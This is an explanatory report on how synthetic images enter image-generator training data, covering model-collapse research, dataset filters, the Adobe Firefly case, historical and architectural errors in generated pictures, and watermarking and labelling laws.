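This sum grows without limit, though very slowly, as it does for any fixed real share above zero. The real share can even shrink towards zero, as in the paper's title, but only extremely slowly. In one of the paper's successful examples, about 22% of the new batch is real in round 100 and about 14% in round 1,000. In an unsuccessful one, the share falls to 10% in round 100 and 3% in round 1,000.

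Even a model that avoids collapse in theory could make almost no progress in practice, because its errors can take an impractically long time to disappear. With only real data, halving the expected squared error of the average takes twice as much data. This remains approximately true as long as less than half of each new batch is synthetic. At 90% synthetic, halving the error takes 32 times as much data, and at 99% it takes about a million billion times as much.

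### Selecting or correcting synthetic images

Some researchers think synthetic pictures can be useful if chosen well. The best evidence comes from cases where real data is scarce. When Hataya and colleagues trained an object-recognition program on only 5% of ImageNet, it was right 44.7% of the time. Replacing the missing images with synthetic ones raised this to 52.1%, while replacing them with real photographs from another web collection raised it to 61.4%. Adding synthetic pictures to the full ImageNet dataset did not help.

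Alemohammad and colleagues found something similar in simulations with bell curves. A modest amount of synthetic data improved the results because it carried information from the real samples used to train earlier models. Too much made the results worse, and it took less synthetic data to do so when the generator was biased toward typical samples.

Other methods change the synthetic pictures or how the model uses them. *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024) studies correcting synthetic data before training on it. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) uses a model's own pictures as examples of what to avoid. It also discusses using a verifier, a separate check for choosing which synthetic data to keep.

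A verifier can help only if it draws on information about the subject that the generator lacks. A program could fairly easily reject a picture of a horse with five legs. It would need reliable evidence of what a particular market looked like in 1910 to reject a plausible but false picture of it, and the genuine photographs that provide this evidence would also be better training data. Selection therefore seems less promising for historical pictures than for everyday subjects. Selecting the most attractive pictures instead does not solve the problem, since it reduced variety faster in Alemohammad and colleagues' experiments.

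### Better than the first model, or as good as without synthetic images

In *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), Dohmatob and colleagues responded to the more hopeful results by arguing that mixing in real data does not generally prevent model collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. They also found that collapse tends to be more severe in larger models when the synthetic data differs significantly from the real data.

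Their argument can be illustrated with a generator whose pictures are always 10 units too dark. If those pictures make up 20% of a collection, the average of the whole collection will be 2 units too dark whether it contains 100 pictures or a billion, so more data does not help if the share stays the same.

Turgeman and Tirer reach a different conclusion because their generator learns from the growing collection each round. As more real data arrives, the generator makes smaller mistakes, and so does the next synthetic batch it produces. They also assume that the real data follows a bell curve and that the generator fits one, so more data can correct its errors. Barzilai and Shamir, in *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025), show how much such assumptions matter. They prove that models can avoid collapse under standard conditions, even as the share of real data approaches zero. They also construct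 admittedly artificial cases in which a method that works well on real data collapses almost immediately on synthetic data.

The two sides also compare the final model with different baselines, and Turgeman and Tirer's experiment with a diffusion model shows why this matters. They trained the first model on 5,000 real pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs of animals and vehicles, and its FID was 33.8. They then added 5,000 pictures at a time, with a fixed synthetic share, and trained a model on the whole collection after each addition. The table gives the FID of the ninth model, and the last column gives the FID after training on only the real pictures in that collection.

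| Synthetic share of each new batch | FID of the ninth model | FID with the synthetic pictures discarded |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| 25% | 13.5 | 10.3 |
| 75% | above 27 | 13.8 |
| 100% | 39.7 | 33.8 |

With 75% synthetic pictures, the ninth model was better than the first, so by that standard it had not collapsed. But its FID was about twice what it would have been without the synthetic pictures. The result is reassuring about whether models will get worse than they are now, but it is also strong evidence that synthetic pictures do harm.

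The experiment mostly agrees with the theory. According to the theory, the model should have kept improving slowly at 75%, but almost all the improvement came from the first two additions. Turgeman and Tirer suggest that their simple training method may explain the discrepancy. They ran the full experiment only once, although the differences between the rows are much larger than those they saw when they repeated parts of it.

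Researchers also use the word "collapse" to mean different things. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists eight definitions that Schaeffer and colleagues found in the research. Under the strictest, a model collapses if training on synthetic data makes it any worse than training on real data alone would. Under another, it collapses only if its errors increase catastrophically. Others concern the loss of rare cases. The model trained on 75% synthetic pictures collapsed under the strictest definition, but its errors did not increase catastrophically, and FID cannot show whether it lost rare cases.

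If developers keep their old data and continue to find real pictures, a catastrophic decline looks unlikely. The experiments still give them a good reason to remove synthetic pictures, especially when these outnumber the real ones. How much they would gain depends on what share of their training pictures is synthetic.

### Repeated errors in diffusion models

Recent research has also identified an error that recurs in diffusion models even if they learn perfectly. In practice, these models stop removing noise just before the end because the last steps are numerically unstable, which leaves a trace of noise in the images. The next model learns from these slightly noisy images and adds more noise.

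Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models*, worked out where this process leads. If every round mixes new real pictures with output from the latest model, the results settle into a fixed blend of the true data with different amounts of noise. With a real-data share of 10%, the blend is:

10% with one round of noise + 9% with two rounds + 8.1% with three rounds + …

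On average, the pictures in this blend have been through ten rounds of noise. When 50% of the data is real, the average is only two. The noise has little effect on general features of the data, such as the overall average, but a much larger effect on finer ones, such as small separate groups of pictures. For example, a few photographs of a distinctive regional costume could form such a group and merge into the larger groups around them.

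Developers may be able to avoid most of this damage. Khelifa and colleagues proved that, if the models make no other errors, the build-up of noise eventually disappears when later models stop closer and closer to the end, so that the remaining gap shrinks towards zero. If the gap shrinks only to some fixed size, the build-up is smaller but does not disappear. They also showed that ordinary learning errors make the result less exact but do not completely change it.

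In a companion paper, Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, studied how long those learning errors last. If α is the real-data share, an error made m rounds ago keeps this fraction of its original effect:

remaining effect = (1 − α)²ᵐ

After ten rounds, about 12% of an error remains with 10% real data, and about a millionth with 50%. But each round also introduces new errors, so the model never becomes perfect unless these shrink too. In a test with artificial data, the results after 20 rounds had spread far from the original with 10% real data, were moderately worse with 50%, and remained stable with 90%.

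These results look more pessimistic than Turgeman and Tirer's, mainly because the set-up is different. Khelifa and colleagues assume that developers discard the previous round's training data, so new real pictures never accumulate. They also study errors that recur every round, like those of the generator that always makes its pictures too dark. Developers who keep their old photographs should do better.

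### Rare subjects

The loss of rare subjects is the kind of collapse most relevant to historical pictures, because many places and events survive in only a few photographs. This loss is also easy to miss. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, repeatedly trained models on small pictures of clothing and accessories and tracked how many generated pictures showed bags. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated pictures as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share.

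The total stayed high because two changes offset each other, so counting the bags would not have revealed the loss. The researchers had deliberately altered some of the synthetic pictures before reusing them, which made some typical bags less typical but also made some pictures of other things look enough like bags for the classifier to count them.

The size of the effect may not carry over to commercial models, because the main experiments used training sets of 128 examples and the alterations were artificial, but the difficulty of measuring it probably will. A future model could generate as many pictures labelled "village market, 1910" as before but no longer show how markets differed between regions. Its FID might even improve, as it did in Hataya and colleagues' experiment while variety fell.

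## How synthetic images enter training data and alter pictures of the past

The harm to rare subjects depends on how many synthetic images reach real training sets, and no one seems to have measured this for a large collection taken from the web. Some developers try to remove synthetic images, while others add them on purpose. Adobe gave the best-known figure in 2024, when it said that AI images made up about 5% of the pictures it had used to train its Firefly generator. Researchers know more about the mistakes that future models could learn from synthetic images. Generators tend to show each period in one or two styles, and they get rare kinds of architecture wrong more often than common ones.

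### Collecting pictures and captions

The non-profit LAION built one of the most influential collections, LAION-5B, from the archive of Common Crawl, an organisation that has copied public websites since 2008. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) describes how LAION searched each page's code for images and kept each image's web address with its alt text. This produced 5.86 billion pairs, some of which Stability AI used to train the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion.

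LAION's method ignores all the text on a page except an image's alt text. If the alt text reads "Market day, 1910", a note in the next paragraph that the picture is AI-generated is lost. LAION had finished collecting by early 2022, before most people had used an image generator, so LAION-5B probably contains few synthetic images. A collection made the same way from a 2026 crawl would contain many more.

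Many developers now use an AI model to write a new caption for each picture based on what it shows. One project did this for 200 million images, according to *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of the field. For the synthetic market scene, the new caption might be "a black-and-white photograph of a crowded street market", which would remove the false date. But the same step could remove a village's name from the caption of a genuine photograph, because nothing in the picture shows which village it is. Some developers keep both kinds of caption. Alibaba, for example, trained Qwen-Image on both the original alt text and new descriptions, so a false date could remain in the training data.

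### What the filters remove

Developers then discard much of what they have collected. The *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Meituan, lists five filters:

1. The first removes exact copies and then near-copies.
2. The second removes pictures less than 384 pixels along their shorter side, and very long or narrow ones.
3. The third removes pictures with visible watermarks.
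4. The fourth removes pictures that score below 4.5 on LAION's software for rating beauty.
5. The last uses Meituan's own detector to remove synthetic images.

Suppose a crawl finds three genuine photographs of a village and one synthetic one. Two of the genuine files are previews from an archive's website, only 300 pixels wide, so the second filter removes them. The synthetic picture is large, sharp and unmarked, and only the last filter is designed to catch it. Removing the two previews raises its share of the village's pictures from a quarter to half.

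Meituan added the detector because a small fraction of AI images in the training data had given the model's own pictures a "plastic" or "greasy" texture. This result is more alarming than most published experiments on mixed data would suggest, but the company does not say how small the fraction was. It also gives no error rate for the detector. Detectors have done badly in independent tests, and reposting makes synthetic images harder to detect. Karageogiou, Bammey and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of Detection Performance throughout the Online Lifespan of Synthetic Images*, found that most detectors did worse the longer a synthetic image had been online. An archival-style image that has circulated among nostalgia pages for a year is therefore among the harder ones to detect.

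Tencent, another Chinese company, also removed every picture from any source where it found a high proportion of AI images. The *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) describes an initial pool of more than 10 billion images, of which the developers kept less than 45%. Removing whole sources should work well against a forum for AI art, but it would miss three synthetic pictures among hundreds of scans on a local-history blog, and it could remove genuine photographs from a site that also has many AI images.

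Not every developer looks for synthetic images. The filters listed for *HiDream-I1* (2025) cover indecent content, watermarks, and aesthetic and technical quality, but not AI generation. Developers also have reasons not to filter too strictly. The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial of an extra filter whose rules included limits on brightness and shape. Overall quality fell and the model became much worse at drawing text, so the developers left the filter out. The trial did not test AI detection, but it shows that a filter can remove useful pictures along with poor ones.

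Another common filter checks whether a picture matches its caption, often using a program called CLIP. Synthetic images tend to pass this check easily. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024) found that CLIP scored them, on average, at least as high as real images, and gave fairly high scores to obviously wrong pictures of flutes. Similarly, in the search experiments by Xu and colleagues, most programs ranked synthetic pictures above real ones.

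Meituan also used a detector in the last stage of training, rewarding its model for pictures that the detector classified as real. This is a sensible way to get rid of the plastic texture, but it probably also makes the model's pictures harder for the next developer to filter out.

### Synthetic images that developers add on purpose

Some developers want synthetic images in their training data. *Visual Generation in the New Era* describes how they send many prompts to a leading commercial model and save the results to train their own. One such collection, Pico-Banana-400K, cost about $100,000 in fees. For another dataset, researchers generated 8 million pictures with an openly available model and kept 6 million. Even Meituan, which tried to exclude all AI images from the early stages of training, allowed some hand-picked ones later.

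These images are less worrying than unlabelled ones, because the developer knows that they are synthetic and controls how many there are. Other people may not have this information. Taylor and colleagues note that the public description of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, released in 2024, refers only to "a wide variety of data, including synthetic data".

### The LAION aesthetic filter

The beauty-rating software in Meituan's fourth step is the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which gives each picture a score, usually between 1 and 10. Developers commonly treat a score of 6.5 or more as high quality. To find out which pictures the software scores highly, Taylor and colleagues ran it on 249,351 pictures of works in New York's Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 scored 6.5 or more. The table shows the results for some of the museum's departments.

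| Department | Pictures | Median score | Scored 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 35 |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 15 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 60 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 0 |

The Asian works with top scores were mostly Japanese woodblock prints. Scores differ between departments partly because the software rates flat, realistic pictures higher than photographs of pots and statues. The pattern was the same in a collection of mostly Western art, where almost every work by the French cityscape painter Édouard Cortès scored at least 6.5, but only one of 762 by Picasso did.

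A cut-off of 6.5 would therefore remove nearly everything in the museum. Developers mainly use a cut-off that high to choose a small set of pictures for the final stages of training. Meituan's cut-off of 4.5 would remove far fewer pictures, but still more than half of the Greek and Roman ones. Most of the museum's photographs would pass, but they are well-scanned works by skilled photographers, and a faded snapshot of a village street might score lower.

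LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, trained the software on 428,632 pictures that people had rated. About 60% came from an online photography contest, and 34% were AI images that enthusiasts had generated and rated in 2022. The software does not necessarily score AI images higher than real ones, since the enthusiasts gave some of them low ratings, and the audit did not compare real and synthetic pictures of the same subject. But it tends to give high scores to realistic scenes such as an archival-style image with good composition and lighting.

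### Adobe Firefly

When Adobe released Firefly in 2023, it said it had trained the generator mainly on licensed pictures from Adobe Stock. It called Firefly "commercially safe", unlike rivals such as Midjourney, which were trained on pictures taken from across the web. In April 2024, Bloomberg Government's *Adobe’s ‘Ethical’ AI Firefly Used Rivals’ AI Images for Training* reported that Adobe had also trained Firefly on AI images, including some from those rivals.

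Adobe trained Firefly on images from its own library, Adobe Stock, rather than from the web. Contributors had made the AI images with Midjourney and other generators and uploaded them there. Shibu, citing Bloomberg in *Adobe's Firefly Image Generator Was Partially Trained on AI Images From Midjourney*, reports that contributors had to declare that they had used AI, but not which generator. Adobe paid some of them bonuses because their AI images had gone into Firefly's training data. Its employees had disagreed about using these images since the early stages of the project. According to iMore, one employee wrote that the AI images improved the training data and that Adobe had decided to keep them for the commercial version.

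Adobe answered that AI images made up only about 5% of the training data. Tom's Guide's *Adobe Firefly used thousands of Midjourney images in training* reported a spokesperson's statement that every image on Adobe Stock, including the AI images, "goes through a rigorous moderation process" to exclude trademarks, recognisable characters, logos and artists' names. But a social media post quoted by Creative Bloq claimed that many of the AI images had artists' names in their metadata, left over from the prompts. The post gave no count.

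Rebecca Tushnet, a law professor at Harvard, thought training Adobe's Firefly on AI images probably didn't make it less commercially safe. She said that Adobe did not have to disclose its training data as long as it wasn't misleading customers, but that using Midjourney's images undermined the idea that Firefly was unique (Berkman Klein Center's *Adobe’s ‘Ethical’ Firefly AI Was Trained on Midjourney Images* (2024)). Midjourney's terms also forbade training AI models on its images, according to The Decoder's *Adobe trained its AI image generator on Midjourney images, but it's complicated*.

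The argument was almost entirely about copyright and honest advertising. Adobe's defence does not address historical accuracy, because a moderator who checks for logos and artists' names has no reason to ask whether a market scene ever took place. The case also shows that paying for pictures does not keep synthetic ones out of training data. Adobe could easily have excluded most of them, since contributors had labelled them as synthetic.

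A 5% share probably had little effect on Firefly's overall quality. In the experiment by Hataya and colleagues, even 20% synthetic pictures reduced variety only slightly. The share in Firefly's training data may be very different now. Adobe says it trains Firefly only on public domain content and licensed content such as Adobe Stock, which could include AI images that contributors sell there. At the time of Bloomberg's report, 14% of the pictures in Adobe Stock had an AI label. By March 2026, 48% did.

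### How much training data is synthetic

Adobe's 5% figure comes from the company itself and covers one model. Neither Meituan nor Tencent says how many synthetic images its filters found or estimates how many they missed. Researchers have measured the share of AI images on some websites and the share of AI text on the web as a whole.

| What researchers or companies counted | Date | AI share |
|---|---|---|
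| Twitter profile pictures | published 2024 | 0.05% |
| Firefly's training images | reported 2024 | about 5% |
| Top Instagram results for 13 hashtags | June 2025 | 4.9% |
| Top TikTok results for the same hashtags | June 2025 | about 25% |
| Items on Adobe Stock | March 2026 | 48% |
| English-language web pages (text) | July 2026 | 10% |
| Web pages in all languages (text) | August 2026 | 24% |

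The Twitter figure comes from *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World* (2024), which found 7,723 accounts with AI-generated faces. The researchers designed their software mainly for faces from one popular website, so the figure is weak evidence about other AI pictures. Stanusch and colleagues collected the TikTok and Instagram results, and over 80% of the AI imagery they found was photorealistic. The shares differ so widely that the amount of synthetic material in a training set must depend heavily on which sites the developer uses.

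The text figures come from random samples of the web, but they are useful only as a comparison because they do not cover images. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found signs of AI authorship on 10% of pages from July 2026. Among pages published since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the share was over a third. The second figure is less certain because only 10% to 15% of pages include a publication date and those pages are not a random subset, according to Pew's description of its methods.

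The estimate of 24%, from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, is more than twice Pew's. Pew counted the pages that one detector flagged, while this study used two detectors and corrected for their mistakes. Language does not explain the difference, since this study found more AI text in English than in other languages. AI text was most common on sites that few important sites link to, where 27.5% of pages contained some, compared with 11.6% for the most prominent sites. The less prominent group includes small businesses, local organisations, personal sites and probably many local-history pages, but no one seems to know whether synthetic pictures follow the same pattern.

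### Periods, objects and people

A future model trained on synthetic pictures of the past will also learn to reproduce their mistakes. HistVis, a collection of 30,000 images that De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić made with three generators, gives some idea of what those mistakes would be. If people post such pictures with the date in the caption, the next model is likely to connect each period even more strongly with its default style, such as Stable Diffusion XL's engravings for the seventeenth century. All three generators favoured monochrome photographs for the 1910s, which match the surviving record but not the colours people saw at the time. More synthetic examples would make it harder to generate a picture of the decade in any other style.

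Wrong clothing was the most frequent anachronism in HistVis, but it was scattered across many scenes. Other mistakes were rarer but more predictable. Modern audio devices and ironing equipment almost always appeared when the prompt made them likely. Predictable mistakes are probably worse for training because a model can easily learn them as a pattern. Wrong clothing is harder to notice than the smartphone that appeared in a 1950s scene, so images with this error are more likely to stay online.

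De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić also examined who appears in the pictures. They used software to classify the sex and race of each face. No historical records covered all 100 activities in every period, so they asked GPT-4o to estimate who would plausibly have taken part. For each group, they then calculated:

overrepresentation = share in the pictures − estimated share

For example, if 80% of the people shown cooking were men and GPT-4o's estimate was 30%, men would be overrepresented by 50 percentage points. FLUX.1 showed too many men by this measure, even in scenes of cooking and dining, where GPT-4o estimated that most people were women until the twentieth century. It showed too many women in scenes of education from the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. White people were generally overrepresented in all three models' pictures of earlier periods, but scenes of farming and religion sometimes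 had more non-white people than GPT-4o estimated.

These results are weaker than those on style because they compare one AI model's pictures with another's estimates. GPT-4o's estimates were close to published statistics for education, farming and work, but that check covered only sex and continent and did not cover race. Large differences between the pictures and the estimates probably reflect real errors, but small ones may not.

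### Architectural styles

For *Architecture inside the mirage*, Magrill, Gornstein and colleagues (2026) gave 30 prompts to five image generators, including Midjourney, DALL-E 3 and Adobe Firefly, in January 2025. The prompts asked for buildings in a named style or for specific features, such as a type of column. Each generator made four pictures per prompt, and two architectural historians judged the accuracy of all 600. Only 42% were accurate overall, ranging from 32% for the worst generator to 52% for the best, Google's Imagen 3.

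The researchers also grouped the prompts by how common the style or feature is in architectural history.

| Type of prompt | Sets of four | All four accurate | None accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 75 | 41% | 35% |
| Intermediate | 50 | 28% | 42% |
| Rare | 25 | 4% | 64% |

Besides making mistakes with rare forms, the generators tended to add too much ornament to everything. Doric and Ionic capitals, the carved tops of two famous types of Greek column, are among the best-known forms in architecture, but the generators got only 5% of them right, compared with 95% of the much more ornate Corinthian capitals. They often turned a plain Doric capital into something close to a Corinthian one.

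The generators also confused medieval styles with their nineteenth-century revivals. This kind of mistake could easily spread through training data, because few people would notice the Victorian details in a synthetic "medieval church", and a later model trained on the captioned image would associate those details with medieval architecture.

The percentages make the link between rarity and accuracy look more certain than it is. Only five prompts were for rare styles, and the researchers did not count how often each style appears in the training data. One rare style, Egyptian Revival, came out fairly well, while French Rococo, which they classed as common, did not. The pictures are also almost two years old, and newer generators may do better.

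### Places with few photographs

Places and periods with few surviving photographs are probably the most exposed. A generator has less to learn from, so its pictures of them are more likely to be wrong, as the architecture study suggests. Each synthetic picture also makes up a larger share of what the next crawl finds, and quality filters may remove the genuine photographs if they are small, faded scans. Repeated training on generated pictures also tends to lose rare subjects, even when the pictures contain no mistakes.

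This is an inference from separate findings. No one seems to have trained successive models on historical photographs and compared the results for well-photographed and little-photographed places. The effect could be smaller than those findings suggest, because most people ask for pictures of famous subjects and may never generate one of an obscure village. But someone illustrating a page about the village could caption a generic synthetic street scene with its name. That picture might be the only one labeled as the village in the training set, whereas one such mistake would hardly affect a well-photographed city, especially if developers also train on dated collections from before image generators existed.

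## Watermarks and labelling laws

A company that runs an image generator can hide a mark in every picture it produces, so that other people can look for the mark instead of guessing from the pixels. Google's mark, SynthID, survived nearly all the ordinary handling in the company's own tests, and anyone has been able to check a file for it since October 2026. But many generators have never added such a mark, so a picture without one may still be synthetic. Laws in the EU, China and California now require many companies to mark new synthetic images, but they do little about the images already online.

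### The case for marking at the source

Detectors that look for traces of AI can fail almost completely on new generators, as they did in Tan and colleagues' test. A watermark avoids this problem because its developers choose the signal. The same software can read the mark however realistic the pictures become, and the mark can also identify the company that made them. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues designed Google's mark to work with all of the company's present and future generators (*SynthID-Image*, 2025).

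A mark in the pixels also stays with the picture when someone reposts it without its "made with AI" note. A blogger, an encyclopedia volunteer or the developer of the next image generator could still check it for the mark. Gowal and colleagues expect search engines, social networks and people who assemble training data to run such checks on most of the content shared on the web.

People can see a visible logo without any software, but it spoils the picture, and cropping can remove it. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 put a row of coloured squares on its pictures, but the company let users remove them. Few early images kept a visible mark of any kind. *Crafting Synthetic Realities* (Peng, Qian and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,643 photorealistic images that AI-art accounts had posted between July 2022 and August 2023. Only 1.5% of those on Instagram and 0.8% of those on Twitter had a visible mark. More recently,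 Magrill and colleagues asked several generators for a banana on a black background and found that the companies' labels and marks were inconsistent.

### How an invisible watermark works

A simple watermark can consist of tiny changes in brightness. Suppose a picture has a million pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 255. A program randomly assigns each pixel a plus or a minus and keeps the list secret. It then makes every plus pixel one unit brighter and every minus pixel one unit darker, which nobody would notice. To look for the mark, another program calculates:

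difference = average brightness of plus pixels − average brightness of minus pixels

In an unmarked picture, both groups are random samples of the same pixels, so the difference is usually within a few tenths of zero, compared with about 2 in the marked picture. Compression changes many individual pixels, but over a million pixels most of these changes cancel out. The method is still fragile because the program has to identify each pixel, and even ordinary cropping can disrupt this.

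SynthID uses two neural networks instead of a fixed list. An encoder adds the mark and a decoder looks for it:

1. The generator finishes a picture.
2. The encoder makes an almost identical copy, with small changes that depend on the picture and on a short hidden message.
3. The user receives the marked copy.
4. Later, someone submits a file to the decoder, which gives it a score. The decoder does not need the original picture or the prompt.
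5. If the score is high enough, the software reports a mark. It can then try to read the message, which could identify the company whose generator made the picture.

Developers train the two networks together. The encoder marks some pictures, a program rotates, compresses or otherwise alters them, and the decoder has to tell them from unmarked pictures altered in the same way. Training reduces the decoder's mistakes while keeping the difference between each original and its marked copy below a fixed limit. Developers have to compromise on that limit, because a more visible mark would be easier to read and could hold a longer message. The version that Gowal and colleagues tested holds 136 bits, or yes-or-no values. During development, the team compared marked and unmarked copies side by side, aiming for a mark so faint that they would pick the marked copy only about half the time, as they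 would by guessing.

Black-and-white pictures are harder to watermark. Gowal and colleagues list greyscale photographs and sketches among the cases where a watermark can become visible or fragile. This is especially relevant to archival-style images. Only 2% of the Twitter images and 7% of the Instagram images in Peng and colleagues' sample were black and white, compared with 61% of the fake concentration-camp posts that Possin collected. Developers can also choose not to watermark difficult pictures, such as those that are almost a single colour.

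The software also needs a rule for deciding when a score is high enough. Gowal and colleagues compare the new picture with a set of pictures that they know are unmarked:

p = (1 + unmarked pictures that score at least as high) ÷ (1 + all the unmarked pictures in the set)

For example, if four of 9,999 unmarked pictures score at least as high as the new one, p is 5/10,000, or 0.05%. With a limit of 0.1%, the software would report a mark. It can also make a similar comparison with marked pictures, and give no answer if the score would be plausible for either kind.

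### Resizing, compression, screenshots and printing

Gowal and colleagues tested how well watermarks survive 30 common changes, including rotation, compression, photo filters and added text, using 10,000 photographs from ImageNet. They set each detector to flag about 0.1% of unmarked pictures by mistake. When the strength of each change varied at random, the detector for SynthID found 99.98% of its marks, and the detector for the next best method, Meta's Watermark Anything, found 91%. The table shows the share of marks that survived each change at its harshest setting.

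| Type of change | SynthID | Watermark Anything | Adobe's TrustMark | StegaStamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and brightness | 100% | 84% | 99% | 100% |
| Compression and other loss of quality | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Added text or logos | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Rotation and other changes of shape or position | 100% | 76% | 26% | 16% |
| Several changes at once | 98% | 56% | 21% | 27% |
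| All 30 changes, average | 99.7% | 83% | 69% | 67% |

The results are impressive, but Google chose the changes and trained its watermark to withstand changes of this kind. The researchers also used everyday photographs to test a version intended for partner companies. The rates could be lower for grainy black-and-white pictures.

The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* describes a case from July 2026 involving a hoax image of the US senator Mitch McConnell. The image's SynthID watermark was still readable after people had taken screenshots and shared them on several platforms. This agrees with the laboratory results, but one case is not enough to estimate how often the watermark survives.

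No one seems to have published a figure for how reliably SynthID can be detected after an image is printed and scanned. This is a serious gap for historical pictures, since someone could print a synthetic image in a local-history book and a reader could later scan the page. StegaStamp's developers designed it to survive printing and photographing, but people who rated marked pictures for Gowal and colleagues found more visible flaws with StegaStamp than with any other method in the study. A mark that reliably survives on paper may therefore be harder to hide.

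People can also remove watermarks deliberately, and EBU, the association of European public broadcasters, notes that there are tools that claim to do this.

### Public checking tools

Google introduced SynthID in August 2023. By May 2026 it had marked over 100 billion images and videos, according to the marketing news site PPC Land, and people had used the Gemini app to check for marks 50 million times. That month OpenAI also began adding SynthID to its images and released a checker for its own pictures, as it announced in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026).

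Google's separate checking website was at first open only to early testers, with a waiting list for journalists and researchers. *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) announced a public version on 7 October 2026. Users upload an image, video or audio file and learn whether it contains a mark and whose tool added it, according to *SynthID* (2026), a guide from the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es. The site covers Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao, but not xAI's Grok or Meta AI. It will cover Apple's models "soon", according to *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026). Maldita.es recommends using the best available copy and suggests a reverse image search to find the oldest one online. This search is also useful to historians, because the oldest copy may still have its original caption.

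Stock libraries and search engines need to check far more files than a person could upload by hand. InfoQ's *Google Expands SynthID Adoption for AI Watermarking, Previews Content Detection API* (2026) reports that Google was testing an automated checking service with Shutterstock, Canva and others. Shutterstock could use it to enforce its ban on AI images from contributors, at least for images from generators that add the watermark.

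A positive result can also be wrong. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that Google's tool described five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who had posted them denied it. They could have been mistaken about how the files had been edited, but Google updated the tool after the investigation, which suggests that the tool was at least partly at fault.

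Even a correct result from a watermark check does not show how much of a picture AI invented. If a family historian used Nano Banana to repair a scratch on a portrait of an ancestor, the file would probably come back marked, even though the portrait is a real photograph. An archive that rejected every marked picture would lose such photographs, so it should ask for the unedited scan first. Some edits leave no mark. Google's *We’re bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025) says that an edit may be too small to mark, such as recolouring a small flower in the background.

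### A worked example with one million images

Suppose a library checks a million images, of which 1% are synthetic. Half of the synthetic images carry a readable mark, and the software wrongly flags 0.1% of the genuine ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Genuine | 990 | 989,010 | 990,000 |
| Total | 5,990 | 994,010 | 1,000,000 |

The watermark reader finds 5,000 synthetic images, misses 5,000 and flags 990 genuine ones. About 83% of the flagged images are therefore synthetic, which is enough to justify checking them but not deleting them automatically. The synthetic share is 1% across all the images and still 0.5% among the unflagged ones.

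The results depend heavily on how much of the collection is synthetic. If only 100 of the million images were synthetic, as might be true of an archive that catalogued most of its prints decades ago, the software would find 50 of them and wrongly flag about 1,000 genuine images, so fewer than one in twenty flagged images would be synthetic. On a social media page where half the images were synthetic, almost every flagged image would be synthetic, but so would a third of the unflagged ones.

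For a developer cleaning training data, losing the 990 genuine images matters little unless they include the only photographs of a village. The 5,000 missed images matter more because they could include several pictures of the same poorly documented place.

### Why a missing mark proves nothing

A picture contains SynthID only if the generator added it. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, points out that the tool detects a particular watermark, not AI-generated content as such. Images that people made with ChatGPT in spring 2025 do not carry SynthID from OpenAI, which adopted it a year later. The Midjourney pictures that reached the top of Google's results in 2023 do not carry it either. Openly available models that people run on their own computers may also add no mark.

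OpenAI's checker therefore gives no verdict when it finds nothing, but users may still read "no watermark found" as "genuine". *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire* (Ziv, 2026) makes the related argument that watermarks and detectors could create false confidence in content marked as genuine. As more companies adopt watermarks, people may trust unmarked pictures more, because they will be used to finding marks in synthetic ones. That trust would be partly justified for new pictures, but not for those from the years when few generators used marks.

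Watermarks could also become unreadable with age. Gowal and colleagues note that a company cannot change the marks in pictures it has already released, so its software has to keep recognising every old version. A historian in 2076 will be able to read a mark from 2026 only if someone has maintained that software. Visible labels and catalogue notes do not depend on it.

### Labelling laws

The main laws are Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, China's 2025 labelling measures and the California AI Transparency Act. All three now apply, although the EU and California postponed some duties.

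| Law | Main duties for images | Start |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50 | Generator companies add machine-readable marks | 2 August 2026 for new generators, 2 December 2026 for existing ones |
| EU, Article 50 | Professional users disclose deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| China | Generator companies add visible and hidden labels, and platforms check for them | 1 September 2025 |
| California | Large generator companies add hidden marks, offer visible ones and provide a free checking tool | 2 August 2026, postponed from 1 January 2026 |
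| California | Large platforms show users the provenance records in files | 1 January 2027 |

The EU's labelling rules have two start dates, which has caused some confusion. Constantin (2026), in *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*, gave 2 August for companies that make or use AI, while BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today* gave 2 December. The dates differ because an amendment gave generators already on the market four more months to add machine-readable marks. The European Commission had proposed a longer delay, until February 2027.

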